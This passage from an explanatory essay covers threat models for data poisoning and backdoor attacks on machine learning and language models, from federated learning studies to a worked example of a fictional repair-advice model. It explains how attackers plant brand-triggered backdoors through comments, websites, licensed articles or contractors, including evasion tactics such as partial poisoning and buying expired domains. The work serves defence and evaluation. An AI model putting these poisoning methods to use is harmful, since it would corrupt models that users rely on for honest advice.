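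Poison can therefore stay in a model for as long as people use it, possibly for years. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, explain why even a general loss of accuracy can go unnoticed. A company whose poisoned model is right 80% of the time may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because it has no reliable benchmark for its own application. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* suggests keeping old versions of the dataset and restoring one from before the attack. That works if somebody notices the attack and can date it, but it doesn't fix copies of the model that others have already downloaded.

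The most important argument for assuming the worst case is that if no attack within a threat model can break a defence, the developer doesn't have to guess which attackers it will face. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the strongest guarantee a threat model can offer. Only a proof can provide it, because when a full-knowledge attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

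The same paper says that less informed attackers should not be stronger than fully informed ones. This is true of the best possible attacks, but not always of the attacks researchers run. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, for example, poison prepared on a different model sometimes did more damage than the full-knowledge attack. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete.

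### The case against

Suciu and colleagues warned that overestimating attackers misrepresents the threat to real applications. The error can be large. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* cites an evaluation of attacks on already trained models in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge. Defenders of the worst-case assumption can reply that the 100% is an upper limit and misleads only people who read it as a forecast.

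Unrealistic assumptions can also lead researchers to focus on unlikely attacks. Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty papers about protecting image classifiers from changes too small for a person to notice. They could not find a real system whose attacker had to keep the changes that small. Many of the papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Knocking the sign over would be much easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning, and always hides the sign from the car. Gilmer and colleagues proposed that security researchers base their rules on at least one real system, and choose rules under which neither the attacker nor the defender has a practical method that always wins.

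The best answer to this criticism comes from *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs*, which argues that such research aims mainly at long-term insight into robustness, not at protecting products now. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, also considered small-change research useful basic science. But the group noted that the best solutions to the small-change problem had not carried over to other threat models, which weakens the case for expecting practical benefits later.

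Protection also costs accuracy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* gives a simple break-even rule for attacks on finished models. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks that always fool it, and a hardened model has an accuracy of $A - z$ on all inputs, including attacks. If every mistake costs the same, the hardened model is better only when

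$$z < pA$$

If an undefended model is right on 95% of clean inputs and wrong on every attack, and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a hardened model has to be right at least 94.05% of the time to match it. This leaves out the cost of training the hardened model, which can be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher than for the undefended one. In a similar calculation, Gilmer and colleagues report that one defence of an image classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

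The assumption about equal costs matters a great deal, as the paper acknowledges. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but probably not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. If an attacker's success costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

$$z < \frac{rpA}{1 - p + rp}$$

With $r = 10$, the hardened model in the example is worth having even if its accuracy is only about 86%.

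Finally, a threat model can assume that the attacker knows everything and still leave the defender a chance, as long as it limits how much data the attacker can poison. Levine and Feizi's voting method guarantees some predictions against an attacker who has read all the code and data but can plant only a few items. If half the data is poisoned, however, a learner may have no way to tell which half is clean.

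### Why attacks and defences need different assumptions

Much of this disagreement disappears once the two sides specify what they want to show. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that a threat model allows, and let $h$ be the most harm the developer can accept. The two kinds of claim are

$$\text{the defence holds:}\quad \text{harm}(a) \le h \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}$$

$$\text{the attack is dangerous:}\quad \text{harm}(a) > h \ \text{ for some } a \in \mathcal{A}$$

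Assuming that the attacker knows or controls more adds attacks to $\mathcal{A}$. Proving that a defence withstands every attack in $\mathcal{A}$ then becomes harder, but the result is more valuable because it also covers any smaller set of attacks contained in $\mathcal{A}$. It becomes easier to show that some attack in $\mathcal{A}$ succeeds, though this is less valuable because no real attacker may be able to carry out that attack.

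| Result of the test | Attacker with generous knowledge and access | Attacker with little knowledge and access |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | Weak evidence of a practical threat | Strong evidence of a practical threat |
| The attack fails | Good evidence for the defence, if the attack was well designed | Weak evidence for the defence |

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the bottom-right corner of this table to systems that predict and control their surroundings. It says that a study testing one fixed attack against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep trying.

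### Federated learning and the 250 million phones

Federated learning shows how much the assumed attacker can affect the conclusions of a whole field. In this method, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without handing over their data. Each round has three steps:

1. A server sends the current model to some of the clients, which it usually picks at random.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and sends back the resulting change, called an update.
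3. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and applies the result to the shared model.

Google uses federated learning for word suggestions on its phone keyboard. An attacker who controls some of the phones can poison the data on them and let the normal software produce the model updates. A more powerful attacker breaks into the software and sends whatever updates they like, which researchers call model poisoning.

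Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, found that leading attacks were based on the assumption that an attacker controlled up to 25% of clients, while leading defences were designed for up to 50%. The keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. The researchers argued that realistic limits were 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device used. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among experts, not on counts of actual attackers.

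They then tested attacks that reduced the model's overall accuracy. With plain averaging and no defence, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on the CIFAR-10 photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a dataset of shopping records. Model poisoning by only 0.01% of clients did more damage, reducing accuracy to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on the shopping records. The paper's figures for a third dataset, of handwritten characters, are inconsistent. When the server used one of several known defences, attacks within the realistic limits reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point.

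Random selection explains much of this. If a share $M$ of clients is malicious and the server picks $n$ of them, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is about

$$1 - (1 - M)^n$$

The experiments used 25 to 50 clients per round. With 50, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients takes part in only 0.5% of rounds, while one who controls 25% takes part in practically all of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that real systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round. With 5,000, the 0.01% attacker would take part in 39% of rounds. A single malicious update can ruin the model under plain averaging, so the finding that an undefended system survives model poisoning may not apply to the largest deployments. The finding about simple defences probably does.

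They also measured damage in a way that favoured the defender, comparing the best accuracy the model reached in any round with and without the attack. A server that could not tell which round was best might end up with a worse model.

Their results do support the complaint that worst-case thinking leads to defences that reduce accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of four ways of combining updates on CIFAR-10 when nobody is attacking. The last column is a rough estimate of how likely an attack would have to be for the method to be worth using. It assumes the method completely prevents the 1.5-percentage-point loss in accuracy from data poisoning by 0.1% of clients.

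| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy lost by using it | Chance of an attack at which it pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking any update that is too large | 86.6% | None | Any |
| Multi-Krum, which keeps updates that resemble many others | 86.2% | 0.4 points | Above 27% |
| Taking the median instead of the average | 84.2% | 2.4 points | Never |
| Krum, which keeps only one update | 46.9% | 39.7 points | Never |

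Krum and Multi-Krum have mathematical guarantees against large numbers of malicious clients, but shrinking large updates worked about as well in the tests. Shrinking updates also takes far less computation, because Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients.

The 0.1% limit also has a weakness, because the cost of an attack depends on the number of phones bought, not their share of all clients. At about $25 a phone, the price Shejwalkar and colleagues give, a quarter of the clients would cost over $6 billion in a system with a billion clients, but only $6,250 in one with 1,000, the smallest size they considered realistic. They assume that the company can keep out fake or purchased participants. Where it can't, the old 25% assumption is not absurd for a small system.

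*BadSampler* (2024) responded to the new limits with an attack designed to work within them, using a realistic number of clients, share of malicious clients and level of knowledge. A more basic limitation of the 2021 study is that it covered only general damage. Its appendix notes that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, even though the same technique does little general damage.

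### Backdoors under less ideal conditions

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) tested backdoors under conditions closer to practice. The simulations had 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random each round. Earlier studies had often let a fixed number of malicious clients take part in every round. By the researchers' calculation, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% certain of having at least four in a round. An attacker with ten clients would get four or more into less than 1% of rounds, and none into about a third.

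They also argue that attacks lasting several rounds are almost impossible, because the chance that the server picks a client five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This is correct for one particular client, but an attacker with ten clients only needs the server to pick at least one of them each round, and the chance of that happening five times in a row is about 13%.

The experiments compared an ideal setting, where clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections, with a practical one, where the data and devices varied and some clients lost their connection. Because success often fluctuated, the researchers averaged each attack's success rate over the last 10% of rounds instead of reporting only the final round's rate.

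In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended on both the attack and the data:

- On hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase stayed effective, while three others had much lower success rates.
- On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which a company would notice.
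- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. EdgeCase plants its backdoor in unusual inputs that honest clients rarely have, so their updates do little to correct it. The same is true of backdoors triggered by rare phrases in language models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. Their evidence is stronger for the continuing threat than for the overestimate. The two settings, as they describe them, differ only in how much the clients vary, so the comparison can't show how much of the change comes from random selection or from having fewer malicious clients. They also used no defences, which is somewhat realistic because seven of the nine industry platforms they surveyed listed no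 protection against poisoning. Even their practical attacker controls 10 to 100 times the share of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for data poisoning, so the risk to a system with millions of phones may be even lower.

### Threat models that were too weak

Critics of the worst-case assumption can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk. The 2023 version of *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* rated poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge and "impractical" for those with full knowledge. It put the probability of an attack at about zero in every case. One reason it gave was that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend their effort elsewhere.

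That reasoning is sound for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, but it fails for backdoors like Souly and colleagues', which need only a small number of items. Assuming that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data also underestimates these backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the realistic limits for federated learning only against general damage, so applying them to backdoors could mislead in the same way.

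The 2023 paper also recommends signing each item together with its label, which detects only tampering that happens after the signing. It predicts that earlier attacks will be much harder, but for a few dollars an attacker can buy an expired domain and alter an image hosted there before the developer collects it.

A threat model can even be too strong and too weak at once, if it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model but rules out changes that anyone could make. Gilmer and colleagues examined the leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. Researchers with full knowledge of the model had failed to break it, but they had allowed only small changes to each pixel. When Gilmer's team let the attacker make any change to the background of the image, which leaves the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Another attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew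 a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed only six attempts.

Researchers can also underestimate an attacker by applying the threat model badly. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines a defence that alters a model's written reasoning so that rivals can't use it to train a copy. At stronger settings, copies trained on the altered text did worse than if they had not trained on it. A real attacker would notice this and discard the text, so the low scores made the defence look better than it was.

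### Choosing an attacker to fit the purpose

The right assumptions depend on what the threat model is for.

| Purpose | What the attacker knows | How much the attacker can change | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that a defence holds | Everything except secrets that the developer can easily replace | At least as much as their access allows, plus a margin | The worst harm at several budgets, and the accuracy lost when nobody attacks |
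| Ranking risks | What people with that access usually know, and what they would know after a leak | What they could afford | The likelihood and cost of each attack, and easier ways to the same goal |
| Showing that an attack is feasible | As little as possible | As little as possible | The weakest attacker who succeeded, and how often |

When the purpose is to prove a defence, it makes sense to grant the attacker knowledge more freely than access. One careless employee can leave an attacker fully informed, but no similar mistake would give the attacker 250 million phones. A limit on access is therefore safer to rely on than a secret, if the limit reflects a real cost or barrier. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* similarly recommends basing attackers' budgets on what they can realistically do and testing defences against attackers of several strengths. A developer can then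 see where protection starts to fail, instead of learning only that it fails against the strongest attacker.

Ranking risks requires estimates of likelihood, which a worst-case test can't provide. Apruzzese and colleagues call for threat models that take the attacker's costs into account. For example, the developer of a chatbot that searches the web should probably address false search results before addressing poisoning, because false results are usually cheaper to plant, even if poisoning could do more lasting harm. These rankings go out of date when an attack becomes cheaper, as happened with the 2023 ratings.

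To show that an attack is feasible, researchers should remove every advantage the attack doesn't need. Graf and colleagues' comment-posting attacker is a good starting point. Full-knowledge experiments are useful for finding new attacks, which researchers can then repeat under realistic limits.

Some papers need to test two kinds of attacker. Suppose a company advertises that its filter stops poisoning even by people who know how the filter works. A researcher who uses full knowledge to get poison past the filter has disproved that claim, however unlikely the attack is in practice. To show that the company's customers are in danger, the researcher would have to succeed again with only the access and knowledge of a realistic attacker.

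## Writing a complete threat model: a worked example

Official guidance advises developers to protect their training data but does not specify how strong an attacker to plan for. Developers have to work that out for each data source, as the fictional company below does.

### What official guidance asks for

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines many of the terms used in a threat model. For predictive models, it lists six capabilities an attacker may have, including control over the training data and over the source code of the learning algorithm. It also sorts attackers by how much they know, from white-box to black-box. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and white-box attacks useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. The taxonomy lets developers choose between the two and sets no corruption budget.

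NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives more practical advice. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They tell developers to log where data came from, check hashes, and ask suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. The guidance does not specify an attacker's budget or knowledge, but some of its advice works only against certain attackers:

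- It recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This would not have stopped the gibberish backdoor, which needed about 250 documents however much clean data there was.
- It treats abrupt changes in a model's behaviour as a sign of attack and gradual ones as natural drift. An attacker who adds a little more poison at each retraining would look like drift.
- For web-crawled images, it suggests trusting a caption only if many websites pair it with the same image. This assumes that reaching many websites is expensive, which may not be true of someone with an automated commenting tool.

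The EU's AI Act creates legal duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must manage the origin, collection and labelling of their data, and make it as free of errors as possible. Article 10 does not mention attackers, but the Commission's *Article 15* page shows that Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" and, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, which again leaves the attacker's strength unspecified. A contractor whom the developer pays to write training data is arguably not an unauthorised third party, but the sentence about poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties.

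Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

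### An invented developer

Suppose a company is training a small language model to answer questions about repairing household appliances. The company and its figures are invented, apart from the survival rates for comments. Its training set contains a million documents:

- 900,000 come from a web crawl. The company collected 15 million pages from repair sites, and its filters kept 6% of them. It keeps at most 200 documents from any one site.
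- 90,000 are articles licensed from a publisher. Its 600 authors wrote 150 each, and it delivers 7,500 a month.
- 10,000 are questions with model answers. Twenty contractors wrote 500 each.

The company uses the crawled pages and articles for pretraining and the contractors' answers for fine-tuning.

The attacker earns money from selling washing machines. When a question mentions a certain brand, the attacker wants the model to say that the fault isn't worth repairing and to recommend a rival brand. The attack succeeds if the model does this for at least 10% of questions about the targeted brand. The brand name is the trigger, and owners will type it themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to insert it into anyone's question.

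### Filling in the crawled pages

Anyone can comment on some of the crawled pages. Graf and colleagues' inclusion probability of 0.13% is the chance for each page an attacker tries, and most pages don't take comments. The chance for each comment actually posted is about 4%. Confusing the two changes the answer thirtyfold:

| Stage | Attacker tries 100,000 pages | Attacker posts 100,000 comments |
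|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 3,400 | 100,000 |
| Left after text extraction (71.9%) | 2,445 | 71,900 |
| Left after filtering (5.5%) | About 130 | About 3,950 |

Both columns assume that the company's filters resemble Dolma 3's, that no moderator deletes anything, and that every page is in the company's crawl. The last assumption matters a lot for a developer with a small dataset. If the attacker picked pages from a public archive and the company had crawled only one in a hundred of them, the totals would fall to about 1 and 40.

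Site owners can write entire pages, and whether a page survives filtering depends on its content. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One kind traps crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. FineWeb, a public training dataset, kept only 3.0% of the archived maze pages, but 93.6% of the faulty code from Poison Fountain passed the filters for a code dataset. The company's limit of 200 documents per site restricts an owner more than filtering does, because the owner can make up for filtered pages by publishing more. At 3% survival, about 6,700 pages would fill the quota.

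The company could improve these entries by counting how many of its crawled pages accept comments, inserting test comments into saved copies of those pages, and running its own filters on the copies.

### Filling in the licensed articles and contractors' answers

Almost every licensed article ends up in the training set, so a dishonest author could plant about 150. Someone who broke into the publisher's systems could alter a whole month's delivery or delete articles on how to repair the target brand. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion, so the budget should count removed articles as well as altered ones. If the publisher signed each article when its editor approved it, the company could detect later changes and would mainly have to worry about authors and editors.

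A contractor who writes 500 accepted answers gets all 500 into the training set, nearly four times as many documents as the attacker who tries 100,000 pages. The attacker who posts 100,000 comments gets 3,950 in, but at about 50 tokens each, they contain roughly 200,000 tokens, while the contractor's 500 answers, at 800 tokens each, contain 400,000. Contractors' answers are only 1% of the documents and probably the ones the company trusts most, yet they may be its largest exposure.

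The contractor has one disadvantage. If staff find a single poisoned answer, they can remove everything that person wrote, whereas finding one comment does little to expose the others. Suppose staff notice each poisoned answer with a probability of 1%, independently. The chance that they miss all $k$ poisoned answers is

$$0.99^k$$

If each poisoned answer independently has a 1% chance of being caught, the chance that none are caught is 0.7% for 500 poisoned answers but 61% for 50. A careful contractor would therefore poison only some of their work. The company can measure the detection rate by planting harmless test poison. If the real poison looks like ordinary opinion, the rate could be close to zero.

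The company can't judge from the figure of 250 whether 130 comments are safe or 500 answers are dangerous. That figure is for a gibberish backdoor in pretraining, and the documents were much longer than a comment. The contractors' answers go into fine-tuning, where attacks have needed from about 50 to about 1,000 poisoned examples. Because the company's model is small, it could find its own threshold by adding 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 poisoned answers to private copies of the data and training several models on each, since results vary between runs.

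### The expected attacker and the worst case

The company needs two versions of the threat model because it has two kinds of decision to make.

| Who | Expected attacker | Poisoned documents | Worst case | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenters | Try 100,000 pages | 130 | Comment on every crawled page that allows it | 20,000 |
| Site owners | One site | 200 | Ten sites | 2,000 |
| Publisher | One author | 150 | A whole month's delivery | 7,500 |
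| Contractors | One contractor | 500 | Three working together | 1,500 |

In the expected version, each row describes a different person with ordinary knowledge. Commenters and site owners can run public filtering tools and guess which sites the company crawls. The author knows that the publisher licenses its articles to AI companies. The contractor knows the instructions, the format and their own 500 answers. None of them has seen the rest of the data or the training settings.

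In the worst case, one attacker directs all of these people and has read the clean data, the code and the exact thresholds of every filter. The company keeps only its random seeds secret, and it picks them after the data is complete. The attacker's total is then the sum of the rows, which is 31,000 documents, or 3.1% of the training set.

The expected version helps the company decide what to fix first, but it also needs an estimate of how likely each attack is. If one contractor in 500 would take money to do this, the chance that the company has hired at least one is about 4%. The one-in-500 figure is a guess, and the company should revise it if, for example, it learns that someone has offered its contractors bribes.

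One easy precaution is to assign questions at random. If 200 of the 10,000 questions are about the target brand, each contractor gets about ten of them instead of being able to choose all 200. This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, poisoned answers about chemistry taught a model to advertise an unrelated privacy service.

The worst case helps the company decide what it can promise. Suppose the sales team wants to advertise that nobody can poison the model, including people who work on it. The company would have to test its defences against an attacker who poisons all 31,000 documents and knows those defences. Passing that test would still not guarantee the claim, and a guarantee based on voting would take at least 62,000 models. The company should make a narrower promise, for example that it can detect any change to an article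 after the publisher has signed it. It also should not spend heavily on defences against 31,000 poisoned documents just because they appear in the table, since an attacker is very unlikely to control all four sources.

The company should update both versions before it retrains. NIST notes that in the real cases it lists, including the attacks on Tay and Gmail's spam filter, attackers created their poisoned data after the model's release and relied on later updates to train the model on it. The company should also revise what it assumes attackers know if it publishes its data or its list of sites.

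### What a reviewer should check

A common mistake is to run the experiment with attacker knowledge that the threat model omits. A reviewer can find this by listing every file and setting the attack code uses, then asking how the attacker would have obtained each one. The standard categories may not prompt researchers to do this check. For example, Fendley and colleagues' framework for attacks on language models has six metrics and four kinds of specification, but no heading for the attacker's knowledge.

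A threat model should give the amount of poisoned data as a count as well as a percentage. *WAPP* (2026) presents a firewall that learns from live traffic which inputs a website should accept. Without its filters, learning on one username field degraded when 0.2% of the traffic was poisoned and broke down at 0.5%. There were 990 clean records, so these percentages correspond to about two and five malicious requests, which one person could send by hand. On a site with a million requests, 0.5% would be about 5,000, and the percentage alone does not show whether an attacker there would need five requests or 5,000. The paper gives the number of records, so readers can convert the percentages. If a paper doesn't, reviewers should ask for it, along with the length of the poisoned items.

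The reviewer should also ask what each inclusion rate is a share of, as the two columns for comments show. Many experiments avoid this question by putting the poison straight into the training set. In one of its tests, *WAPP* inserts malicious requests as successful traffic that the firewall has not flagged. This is a reasonable way to study the learner, but it assumes that every poisoned request gets through.

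Some defences work only while they are secret. Signs include a filter tested only on attacks that predate it, or a threshold hidden from the attacker. The reviewer should ask for a second test in which the attacker has the code and the threshold. In the invented company, contractors would soon learn which answers the reviewers reject, so a rule for checking their work would not stay secret for long.

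Finally, the threat model should name the source that the attacker controls, not just a percentage of the training data. In the invented company, even 1% is 10,000 documents. To control that many, an attacker would have to corrupt all 20 contractors, take over more than one of the publisher's monthly deliveries, or post about 250,000 comments. These attacks differ in cost and in who could carry them out, and the company would need a different defence against each.
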